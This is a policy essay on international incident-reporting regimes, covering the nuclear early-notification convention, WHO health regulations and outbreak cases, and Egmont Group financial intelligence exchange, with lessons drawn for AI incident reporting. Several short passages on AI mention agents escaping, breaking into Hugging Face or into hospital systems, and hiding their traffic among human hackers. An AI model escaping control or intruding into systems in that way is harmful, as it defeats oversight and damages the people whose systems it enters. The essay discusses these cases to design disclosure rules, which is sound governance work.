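Experts from 62 countries drafted the Convention in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), 94 delegations adopted it by consensus on 26 September and 50 countries signed immediately. The Convention took effect on 27 October. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

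The new treaty was based on voluntary guidelines for reporting accidents, which the IAEA had published in 1984 with Soviet help. Both superpowers already belonged to the agency, so they had a place to negotiate. Governments with nuclear plants also had a selfish reason to agree, because their voters had become frightened of nuclear power and a promise of openness was an easy way to reassure them. The Soviet government had itself offered in May 1986 to discuss an early-warning system.

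The treaty was also easy to agree on because it required little. The drafting record, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), contains several broader versions of Article 1 that were not adopted. Iran wanted to include nuclear weapons and weapons tests. Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted a duty to report any accident for which a state had taken emergency measures to protect its own population, even if no radiation was likely to cross a border. Italy objected that the final text let the state that had the accident decide whether the effects would cross a border and whether they would be significant there. Italy still called Article 1 unsatisfactory when it ratified the treaty in 1990.

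Weapons were the hardest point. The American delegate had instructions to oppose any mention of them, even an implicit one, until the day before the experts finished. The compromise was Article 3, which lets states report weapons accidents without naming weapons or obliging anyone to report. All five recognised nuclear powers then promised to notify such accidents voluntarily if they might affect other countries, and Britain wrote its promise into its ratification. India complained that the treaty discriminated between states with and without nuclear weapons, but ratified because of these promises. India said it gave public declarations of policy the same weight as other international commitments.

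The Convention also does not cover compensation. West European governments estimated their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Soviet Union refused to consider paying. The Convention would probably have taken much longer to negotiate if warning other countries had also meant admitting liability.

### The voluntary systems beside the treaty

Most nuclear incidents never threaten another country, so the Convention does not apply to them. A law-journal note from the period, *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, recommended amending the treaty to cover all nuclear incidents. States preferred to keep the reporting of incidents that posed no cross-border threat voluntary.

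The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency jointly run a reporting system for unusual events at power plants. National regulators describe what happened, why, and what the operator changed afterwards. Only regulators, operators and other approved bodies can read the reports, which makes it easier for regulators to be honest about mistakes. The reports let one country learn from a failed valve in another without having had the accident itself.

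Plant operators founded their own organisation, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. They modelled it on an institute that the American industry had set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Engineers from other companies visit a plant, watch how people work and give their findings to its managers in confidence. A manager may well be more open with a fellow engineer than with an inspector who can close the plant. But the public can't tell whether a plant has ignored the advice.

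The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database covers stolen, lost or smuggled material. More than 140 states take part and have reported more than 4,000 incidents since 1993. Again, states decide what to report, and the details are for official use.

The best-known tool is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which is meant to help the public understand an accident rather than to trigger a response. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the last. Participating states rate their own events and agree to tell the IAEA about those at level 2 or above, within 24 hours if possible.

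### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan notified the IAEA the same day. It could hardly have kept the accident secret, because television cameras filmed the explosions and monitoring stations across the northern hemisphere detected radioactive traces within about two weeks.

The follow-up information was much less satisfactory. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, publicly asked Japan for faster and more detailed reports and flew to Tokyo to press for them. Japan rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. By then, two Japanese agencies had estimated the release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels of iodine equivalent, around a tenth of Chernobyl's. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. A foreign government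 that relied on the scale to decide how to protect its citizens in Japan would have waited a month for the correct rating. In April, South Korea complained that it had received no notice before the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea.

Japan also failed to use a warning it received. American aircraft measured radiation around the plant from 17 to 19 March and found a heavily contaminated strip to the north-west, with readings above 125 microsieverts an hour. At that rate, a person outdoors receives the annual limit for the public in eight hours. The United States gave the results to Japan within days, but the ministry and the regulator that received them did not pass them to the prime minister's office, and the government did not use them to plan evacuations.

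In September 2011, IAEA members adopted an action plan on nuclear safety, which was not binding. They did not change the Convention.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, a laboratory in Milan found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal from spent nuclear fuel, in the air. It alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network of European laboratories that swap such readings, and other laboratories soon detected the metal too. The IAEA asked countries in the region whether an accident had occurred there. None reported one that could explain the cloud.

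*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) reports more than 1,300 measurements from 29 countries. Concentrations ranged from less than a millionth of a becquerel per cubic metre of air to more than 0.15 becquerels, with the highest in Romania. The paper estimates the release at about 250 terabecquerels and traces it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel at the Mayak plant. The cloud was almost pure ruthenium, whereas a reactor accident would have released many other substances. The fuel had also left its reactor only about two years earlier, which is unusually soon for reprocessing. The paper suggests that the release may have been connected to an attempt to make a strong radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy.

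Russia's weather service confirmed in November that it had measured very high levels near Mayak. At one station, the level was almost a thousand times that of the month before. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied that Mayak was the source, and a Russian commission suggested that the source was a falling satellite. Russia has never acknowledged an accident.

Russia may not have broken the Convention. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state. France's radiation safety institute judged that a release of this size in France would have required protective measures for several kilometres around the site. Under the trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed in 1986, such measures would have required a notice.

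Governments still detect small amounts of radioactive material that they cannot immediately explain. *Radioactive Substances Have Been Found In The Air In Finland*, published by Charter 97, reports that Finland found traces of cobalt and other radioactive metals over several cities in January 2026 and did not know their source. Finland's radiation authority said that ordinary maintenance at a power plant can release these metals.

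### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five Rosatom employees. The defence ministry first attributed the explosion to a rocket engine and said no harmful substances had escaped. In Severodvinsk, about 30 kilometres away, the city administration announced a brief rise in radiation and then deleted the notice. The weather service later put the peak at 1.78 microsieverts an hour, about 16 times the normal level. It also found short-lived isotopes of barium and strontium, a sign that a nuclear reactor had been running. American officials said the explosion happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea.

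Hardly any radiation left Russia. Norway measured a tiny amount of radioactive iodine near the border but could not establish that it came from the explosion. Russia could again say that no other state was at risk, whether the device counted as a reactor under Article 1 or as a weapon under Article 3.

Other countries had less evidence than in 2017. Stations in the international test-ban monitoring network detected the blast, but two of the network's radiation stations in Russia stopped sending data within days, and two more followed. Because the test-ban treaty is not in force, Russia could reply that it sends such data voluntarily. The stations later resumed sending data. A monitoring network that seems independent can therefore depend on the country being monitored.

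### What carries over to AI

The practical parts of the Convention would work for AI almost unchanged, including Article 7's requirement for a contact office staffed day and night. The Convention also separates the notice of an accident from the details, which would suit AI particularly well because a government could admit that an agent had escaped while restricting information on how it got out.

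States should not copy this trigger for AI, though. An official often cannot tell which countries an agent's online actions will affect, so a rule that depends on significant harm abroad would make it even easier for governments to stay silent than it was for Russia in 2017. The trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland unsuccessfully proposed in 1986 adapts better, because it depends on what the state itself has done. An equivalent for AI might be a company shutting down a model in an emergency, or an authority ordering it to.

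The biggest difference is that AI incidents are harder for other countries to detect and trace. The mixture of isotopes in a radioactive cloud shows what kind of accident produced it, and the wind shows roughly where it came from. An AI agent can work through rented servers in any country, and its traffic may look like a human hacker's, so the victim may be unable to tell whose it is, as Hugging Face found. Dobrynin argued for telling the world because others would notice anyway. That is often untrue of AI, so governments have one less reason to speak up. Better tracing of agents would restore some of the pressure to disclose, as would helping countries that cannot do their own monitoring, along the lines of Article 8.

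Instruments alone are not enough, as Finland found on 27 April 1986, when officials missed an alarm. After such a miss, officials may overreact to the next alarm. Later that year, Finland reported high radiation at the port of Kotka, but the cause was faulty gauges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Gauges Goofed--Finland*. AI monitoring will produce both missed alarms and false ones, probably more often, because there is no agreed unit for measuring how dangerously an agent is behaving.

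Companies in an AI version of WANO would also be showing their methods to direct rivals, since they sell to the same customers. WANO mostly avoids this problem because nuclear operators in different countries seldom compete for customers. Nuclear operators also share an interest in preventing accidents, because an accident at one plant can turn voters against all of them. AI companies may have the same shared interest.

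AI does not yet have a body like the IAEA, where rival governments were already members and the 1984 guidelines were ready to adapt into a treaty. Those guidelines did not make the Soviet Union warn anyone. When asked what difference the new treaty would have made, Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, said only that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". But the experts in Vienna could hardly have finished the treaty text in four weeks without the guidelines.

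## Outbreak reporting and the sharing of virus samples

Governments accepted a duty to report disease outbreaks decades before they accepted one for nuclear accidents, but by 2002 it covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) explains that surveillance under the rules then in force, which dated from 1969, depended entirely on the information governments chose to provide. When a new kind of pneumonia appeared in southern China in November 2002, China had no legal duty to tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency.

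### SARS

The first known patient with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) fell ill in Guangdong province in mid-November 2002. On 27 November, a Canadian system that scans online news in several languages picked up signs of an influenza outbreak in southern China. According to *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025), the WHO formally asked for more information and the Chinese government dismissed the request. The WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after Hong Kong media reported an epidemic. This time China confirmed the outbreak, with 305 cases and five deaths, and said it was under control.

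On 21 February 2003, a doctor who had treated SARS patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Carlo Urbani, a WHO epidemiologist in Vietnam, reported on 28 February that he suspected a new contagious disease. He died of it a month later. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, almost four months after the first case. It still did not know how fast the disease spread or which measures would work, because China had refused to let WHO investigators in. By July, SARS had infected about 8,100 people and killed 774.

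The WHO had heard about the outbreak early enough, but as Ge explains, the old rules barred it from warning its members unless the country concerned agreed. States had been trying to revise the rules since 1995 with little progress. After SARS, they finished in about two years. They adopted the new International Health Regulations in May 2005, and the regulations took effect in June 2007. Negotiators agreed early on that states should report outbreaks, but they argued for longer about what the WHO could do with the information, because governments feared the economic damage it could cause.

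### How a report reaches the WHO

The text enclosed with the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current procedure. Each state names a point of contact that the WHO can reach at any hour. When local health workers report something urgent, national officials have 48 hours to assess it, using a decision tree in Annex 2. If the event qualifies, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A slow assessment delays the notice without breaking the 24-hour rule.

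A state must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, without first applying the decision tree. Officials must always use the tree to assess outbreaks of certain other diseases, such as cholera and Ebola, and any event of potential international concern, even if the cause is unknown. Amendments adopted in 2024 specifically mention clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which is how both SARS and COVID-19 first appeared.

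The tree has four questions, and answering yes to two of them is enough to require a notice. The table applies the questions to Guangdong on 10 February 2003 and treats SARS as an unidentified pneumonia, which it was at the time.

| Question in Annex 2 | Guangdong, 10 February 2003 |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes. About 300 people had fallen ill. Around a third were health workers, and the annex lists cases among health staff as a sign of high impact. |
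| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes. Nobody had identified the cause. |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes. Guangdong borders Hong Kong, and huge numbers of people travel between them. |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Yes. The annex counts enquiries from foreign officials or international media, and China was receiving them. |

By late January, provincial investigators knew that an unidentified pneumonia was infecting hospital staff, so under the new rules the answers to the first two questions would have required China to notify the WHO about two weeks earlier than it did. On 27 November, when there were only a few patients and no known link between them, Chinese officials could truthfully have answered no to most of the questions, but the rules would still have required them to reply to the WHO's enquiry.

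A decision tree like this would work better for AI than the nuclear convention's trigger, because officials would not have to show that an event could cause significant harm abroad if two of the other signs were present. The break-in at Hugging Face, which California did not count as reportable, would probably have qualified under an AI version of Annex 2 as unusual and likely to spread across borders. But escapes by AI agents will not seem unusual for long if they keep happening, so the questions would need regular revision.

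### What the WHO can do if a state stays silent

Article 9 lets the WHO use reports from other sources, such as journalists, doctors and laboratories. It must first ask the state concerned to verify the report. The state has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply and whatever public health information is available. The WHO then offers to help assess the event. If the state declines and the risk is great enough, the WHO "should" share what it knows with other states, a change from "may" in the 2005 text.

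Governments must also report risks outside their own territory. If one finds an imported case of a disease or contaminated goods, it must, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours. A similar rule for AI would cover a safety institute that finds a danger in a foreign company's model. Neither the Corfu Channel judgment nor the 2001 articles on transboundary harm covers that case.

The WHO faces tighter limits on sharing information that a state has volunteered. Unless the state agrees, the WHO cannot make a notification generally available to other states until one of several conditions is met, such as the WHO declaring an international emergency, confirming that the disease has crossed a border, or finding that the state cannot contain it. The WHO can inform the public only if, in addition, other information about the event is already public and an authoritative account is needed.

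The same protection covers a state that consults the WHO about an event too uncertain to assess with the decision tree. Such an event resembles a near miss in AI. The protection does not cover rumours that the WHO finds in the press, so officials who expect the news to come out anyway can keep more control over it by reporting early.

The WHO's director-general decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alert under the regulations. The state where it occurs can object, but if they still disagree after 48 hours, a committee of experts advises the director-general. Ge notes that at least one of the experts is nominated by that state. The measures the WHO then recommends are not binding, and it cannot fine a state for hiding an outbreak.

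### States detect outbreaks sooner than before

Chan and colleagues (2010) were the first to measure whether outbreak reporting had become faster worldwide. They worked out when each outbreak between 1996 and 2009 started, when somebody discovered it and when the public heard about it. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, added five years of data, for a total of 347 outbreaks from the WHO's public bulletins. They excluded seasonal diseases and single cases.

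The hazard ratio for discovery was 1.84 when comparing the period after June 2007, when the regulations took effect, with the period before. On any given day, someone was 84% more likely to discover an undiscovered outbreak after that date than before it. For public announcements the ratio was 1.18, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.49, so there may have been no improvement.

The regulations may not explain the faster discovery either. When Kluberg and colleagues compared the periods before and after different years, the largest improvement came in 2005, two years before the regulations took effect. States might have started preparing as soon as they adopted the new rules. But SARS had also frightened governments into improving their surveillance, and the internet was making outbreaks easier to spot.

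The study's breakdown by country may help explain why announcements did not speed up as much. The table shows the median number of days from the start of an outbreak.

| Outbreaks, 1996–2014 | Discovery | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 32 |
| Africa | 27 | 43 |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |
| Most democratic quarter of outbreak countries | 17 | 23 |
| Least democratic quarter | 10 | 32.5 |

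The least democratic countries seem to have discovered outbreaks sooner than the most democratic ones but announced them later, as one would expect if some governments were hiding them. The difference is suggestive at best, because the margins of error overlap and the two middle groups do not fit a simple pattern. Kluberg and colleagues found no noteworthy trend by type of government. The data also omit any outbreak that a government hid completely, since it would not be in the WHO's bulletins.

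More recent figures from Africa show a similar split between detection and notification. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* reports that the median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days in 2017 to four in 2019, while the median time to notify rose from one day to four. The slower notification need not reflect reluctance, since officials who catch an outbreak earlier have fewer patients and test results to go on and may need longer to decide whether it is worth reporting.

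### The cost of reporting an outbreak

When a country reports an outbreak, others often close their borders to people or goods from there. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that governments hide outbreaks because other states cannot credibly promise not to impose excessive restrictions. Every state would be safer if all of them reported quickly, but the one that reports first faces the restrictions.

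Worsnop examined how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and whether delays came from reluctance or only from poor surveillance. *Concealing Disease* (2019) concludes that reluctance also caused delays. Better laboratories alone would therefore not fix the problem, and governments would also need to reduce the economic and political harm that states face when they report.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* treats meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002 as a natural experiment, because the incentives to report changed twice in that period. In 1988, after an outbreak linked to the Hajj pilgrimage to Mecca, vaccination requirements for pilgrims became stricter. Fewer countries then reported meningitis, especially among those that had reported relatively few cases before. In 1996, after another large outbreak, a new international scheme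 began supplying vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks. Reports then increased among countries that had previously reported none.

Other things were changing in Africa at the same time, so the study cannot prove that the incentives caused the changes in reporting. But reporting moved in the expected direction both times, first down and then up, which makes a coincidence less likely. A government might likewise be more willing to disclose an AI incident if the warning brought experts who could help it contain the damage.

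Ge tested whether the threat of exposure also works by counting notices in the WHO's outbreak bulletins before and after the 2005 reform, comparing states that are politically close to the United States with states that are not. Notices from states isolated from the United States and its allies increased after the reform. Ge found no such effect for states isolated from China or Russia. Her explanation, also set out in a formal model, is that politically isolated states expect harsher border restrictions and less help, so they had more reason to hide outbreaks while they still could.

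An earlier draft of *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2022) repeated the comparison using the number of outbreaks instead of notices, to check that these countries were not simply having more outbreaks. The pattern disappeared. According to the draft, a notice appears only after the country has confirmed the outbreak, so the number of notices cannot distinguish governments that came forward themselves from those that confirmed an outbreak because the WHO was already asking about it. The difference hardly matters to people in other countries, as long as the confirmation comes quickly.

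### Omicron

South Africa in November 2021 is the usual example of a country that suffered for being honest. Laboratories in the province of Gauteng noticed unusual results in their COVID-19 tests, and by 23 November sequencing had revealed a heavily mutated variant. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November and told the public the next day. Britain announced that evening that it would stop flights from six southern African countries. The European Union and the United States announced restrictions on 26 November, the day the WHO named the variant Omicron and advised against such measures.

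Dutch laboratories soon found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at sequencing viruses. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, when Omicron was already spreading fast in both countries.

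Such restrictions are common. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites a finding that over 30% of governments violated the travel recommendations made under the regulations during an Ebola outbreak. It also says that countries disregarded the regulations by imposing blanket travel bans at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Worsnop says that many barriers do little to stop a disease, but governments can point to research, cited by Ge, showing that border restrictions can help contain an outbreak in its early stages. A minister who has one day to decide about a new variant can't know whether restrictions would still come early enough to help.

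South African scientists reported two more variants in April 2022, so the travel bans that followed their report of Omicron evidently did not silence them. They were free to publish and had a strong tradition of doing so. Officials in a more secretive country may have concluded from the bans that it was better not to report a new variant.

Other countries could react similarly to a government's report of an AI incident by blocking the products of the company involved. But blocking a dangerous model can stop further harm, whereas closing a border does not stop a virus that has already crossed it. Governments could therefore promise to limit any block to the affected model and lift it once the company has fixed the problem, but it would be unreasonable to ask them to promise never to block anything.

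### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, the health authority in Wuhan posted a notice on its website about 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, and the WHO's office in China found it. The WHO asked the Chinese government for verification on 1 January and received information about the cases on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the regulations allow.

Many people nevertheless believed that China itself had reported the outbreak to the WHO, partly because an early WHO timeline gave that impression. A fuller version published in June 2020 made clear that WHO staff had found the notice.

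China says it was open from the start, noting that it sent regular updates from 3 January and shared the virus's genome on 12 January. Critics reply that Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week earlier, and that a team in Shanghai published a genome on 11 January without official permission. Police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who had warned their colleagues. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The WHO praised China's cooperation in public, but in recordings obtained by the Associated Press, its officials complained privately that they were not getting enough data.

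Taiwan and the WHO disagree about what one early message conveyed. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, emailed the organisation on 31 December to ask about cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan, and mentioned that the patients were in isolation. Taiwanese officials later said that any health professional would have understood this as a hint that the disease was contagious. The WHO said the email was a request for information and did not mention human-to-human transmission. The email could be read either way, which is a good argument for a standard form that requires senders to state plainly what they suspect.

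The 2005 rules helped the WHO get faster answers. In 2002, China could dismiss the WHO's first enquiry and say nothing more for over two months, whereas in 2020 it answered within about two days. The rules were less effective at getting complete answers, since the WHO had no right to send in investigators or inspect hospital records. The WHO was also slow to use the powers it had. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that it could have declared an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before it did. It is still unclear how much Chinese officials knew before 31 December, partly because China has never released all the patient data outside experts asked for.

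### Indonesia stops sending viruses

To develop a vaccine, scientists need the virus, or at least its genetic sequence, as well as a warning. For decades, countries sent influenza samples free of charge to a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, which passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers.

Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007. The virus had killed more people there than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's permission. In a pandemic, rich countries would buy most of the vaccine and Indonesia would probably get little of it. She claimed that Indonesia had sovereignty over viruses found in its territory, borrowing the idea from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives states rights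 over their genetic resources.

Foreign health officials pointed out that holding back samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because nobody could check whether the virus was becoming more contagious or whether existing vaccines would work against it. But Supari was also right that, under the existing arrangement, the countries with the most infections gave away the raw material for vaccines and then had to compete with much richer buyers for the vaccines themselves. When a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, wealthy countries had already reserved most of the vaccine.

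The International Health Regulations require a state to send public health information about an outbreak, including laboratory results "where possible", but they do not mention sending the virus itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether Indonesia was breaking the rules.

After four years of talks, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. States are expected to share influenza viruses with pandemic potential quickly, and companies that receive them sign a contract. A vaccine manufacturer must choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as doses are produced, or reserve at least 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the WHO's network of influenza laboratories also pay towards its work, about $28 million a year in total.

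The framework is not a treaty, but each contract is binding on the company that signs it. This gets around states' reluctance to bind themselves. The framework's two big gaps are that it covers only influenza with pandemic potential and does not clearly cover genetic sequences. A company can now download a sequence and start designing a vaccine without receiving a physical sample, so it may never need to sign a contract.

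Incidents involving AI agents could lead to similar bargaining. If an agent broke into the computers of a country's hospitals, the hospitals would have logs and copies of malicious code that the developer needs to fix its model. The government could ask for something in return for sharing them, such as early access to the fix or the means to test AI models itself. But it might delay sharing urgent evidence while it negotiates, as Indonesia did with virus samples, so it would be better to agree on terms before an incident.

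### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO members adopted a broader treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. It extends the idea behind the influenza framework to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that share donated.

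The negotiators left the hardest part for an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is to set out how samples and sequences are shared and what companies must give in return. The treaty does not yet bind anyone, because states cannot sign it until they have adopted the annex.

Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. When they failed, the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, gave them another year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a report from a German political foundation. In July they were considering two models, one from the African countries and one from the EU. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, recognised databases for genetic sequences and binding contracts. The models differ on where the samples and data should be held, who may use them on what terms, and when a company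 begins to owe something in return.

The contracts are also in dispute. One option is to write complete standard contracts into the annex, which would tell companies their obligations in advance and give poorer countries more certainty. The other is to set only minimum requirements and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer. This would be more flexible, but the WHO might have to bargain during an emergency, when manufacturers have the most leverage.

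The talks have been slow even on basic definitions. In September, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network. One open question was whether to exclude influenza, which the 2011 framework already covers.

A two-week session in November went better. The Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). But nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced an agreement, and negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments again promise to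 finish the annex in time for the assembly in May 2027.

States have found it much harder to agree on sharing virus samples than on sending outbreak warnings. A warning harms the sender once, through travel bans or embarrassment, while a sample can be worth billions of dollars to a company, and the rules for sharing it affect who gets the vaccine first.

### The United States rejects the amended regulations

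The Pandemic Agreement is a treaty, so it binds only the states that ratify it. The amendments to the International Health Regulations instead bind every party that did not reject them in time, as the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, explains. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which took effect for most states on 19 September.

Besides changing the reporting rules, the amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely and overwhelming health systems. They also require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. A new committee of member states will help countries carry out the rules, but it cannot punish those that don't.

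The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, one day before the deadline (Reuters, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the changes would "significantly expand" the WHO's authority and give it undue influence over American health policy. They also said the amendments did too little to protect the WHO from political influence, especially from China. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that member states, including the United States, had negotiated the amendments themselves, and that the WHO had never had the power to impose lockdowns or travel restrictions (Cullinan, *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on ‘Inaccuracies’*, 2025).

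Tedros is right about the text of the regulations, which defines the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice" and affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The WHO's power to pass on information about an outbreak against a government's wishes limits sovereignty, and the amendments slightly strengthen it. But Ge's findings suggest that the United States gives up little through this power and gains a lot of information, because the power mainly affects states that are isolated from the United States and its allies. If Kennedy and Rubio worry about China hiding an outbreak, they have a good reason to want such a power. Their distrust of the WHO is a more coherent objection, since someone has to decide when a risk is serious enough to override a government.

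A fairer concern about sovereignty is that a state that does nothing within ten months is bound by the amendments, even if its parliament has never voted on them. Eleven states rejected the amendments. Seven of these, including Germany and Canada, did so because they needed parliamentary approval first, and they can withdraw their rejections once they have it. The other four, the United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy, appear to have objected mainly on political grounds. The South Centre calls the rejections misguided.

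States that reject the amendments are still bound by the earlier text, including the duty to notify the WHO within 24 hours. The United States' obligations are less certain, because it left the WHO in January 2026 and the regulations have no clear rule for a member that leaves.

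## Information exchange among financial authorities

Financial authorities have mostly avoided treaties and rely on agreements between agencies. One of their networks can still punish a member by cutting it off from the other members' information. The WHO, by contrast, cannot punish a state for hiding an outbreak, even though doing so breaks binding rules.

### How the Egmont Group exchanges information

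The Egmont Group is a network of financial intelligence units, the national offices to which banks report transactions that look like money laundering or terrorist financing. It is named after the palace in Brussels where its founders first met in 1995. It had 186 members in July 2026, according to its *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026).

Suppose a bank in Warsaw reports a customer who has received large sums from an unknown company in Singapore. Poland's financial intelligence unit can ask its counterpart in Singapore who owns the company. Under the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), the Polish unit should describe the case, the link to Singapore and what it wants to do with the answer. It should not send the same question to many countries without a good reason. Singapore's unit should be able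 to search any records it could search for its own cases. The principles encourage Singapore's unit to send at least a partial or negative answer within 30 business days, or sooner if the Polish unit can justify the urgency.

Singapore's unit might also notice the payments first and tell Poland without being asked. This is a spontaneous disclosure, the closest thing in finance to a risk warning. The principles encourage such disclosures but do not require them, and the recipient does not have to reply.

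Financial intelligence units often volunteer information. In 2024 they sent each other 22,625 requests but made 106,736 spontaneous disclosures to foreign authorities, according to a survey in the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026). Not all of these disclosures were strictly voluntary, because EU law obliges units to forward reports that concern another member state. They are also few compared with the 22.6 million reports of suspicious activity that units received that year. Still, units are clearly willing to volunteer information, perhaps because a disclosure usually embarrasses a private customer and not the government that sends it. A warning about an AI system is more likely to embarrass one of the sender's own companies.

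Messages travel over the Egmont Secure Web, an encrypted network that the members own, or over an equally secure alternative. The recipient may use the information only for the stated purpose and needs the sender's consent to pass it on, a rule known as originator control. Since 2022, a unit that names the intended recipients in its request may assume consent unless the sender explicitly refuses, so investigators no longer have to wait for separate permission from abroad before showing the answer to a prosecutor.

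The principles also limit the excuses for not answering:

| A unit may refuse if | A unit may not refuse just because |
|---|---|
| the other unit cannot protect the information | the request also concerns tax |
| the other unit does not reciprocate, or has repeatedly cooperated badly | bank secrecy laws apply |
| an answer would impede an investigation or court case | an investigation or court case is under way |
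| lawyers hold the information under professional privilege | the other unit is a different kind of body, such as a police office |

A unit must justify any refusal. National security is not a listed ground for refusal, although a unit can withhold consent for further use of the information it shared if that use would be clearly disproportionate to its state's legitimate interests.

The group describes as binding both these principles and its charter, which it last revised in November 2025 (Egmont Group, 2025). But its members are agencies, and no court enforces the rules between them. The group enforces them itself through sanctions, which begin with a warning and escalate to bans from meetings and training, loss of access to the secure network, suspension and, in the worst cases, removal (Egmont Group, 2015).

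### Nigeria's suspension

Nigeria set up its unit in 2004 inside the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, which investigates fraud and corruption. The group accepted this arrangement at first but expressed concern about the unit's independence in 2013, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

In July 2017 the heads of the other units suspended Nigeria by consensus. The Egmont Group (2017) said Nigeria had repeatedly failed to address concerns about how it protected confidential information, including information from foreign units, and about its unit's independence from the commission. Foreign units therefore could not be sure who would read the tips they sent to Nigeria.

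Nigeria lost access to the Egmont Group's network and faced possible expulsion. Daily Trust's *Panel seeks stemming of illicit financial flows in Africa* reports that the country no longer received information it needed to track illicit money. Nigerians also had reason to worry about their banks. TheCable's *Buhari’s anti-graft war suffers massive setback as Egmont Group suspends Nigeria* reports that an earlier blacklisting had stopped foreign banks from handling payments for Nigerian ones and denied Nigerians foreign credit cards.

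BusinessDay reports that the group set out three demands for Nigeria in a letter discussed in March 2018, including legal guarantees of the unit's autonomy and protection for the intelligence it received. Nigeria's parliament then passed a law on the unit. In September, inspectors made an unscheduled visit to its office in Abuja, according to Realnews' *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* (2018). The Egmont Group (2018) announced that the heads of the units, meeting in Sydney later that month, had decided that the law resolved their concerns and lifted the suspension. The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria back as an active member of Egmont Group* confirms that the unit was soon back on the secure network.

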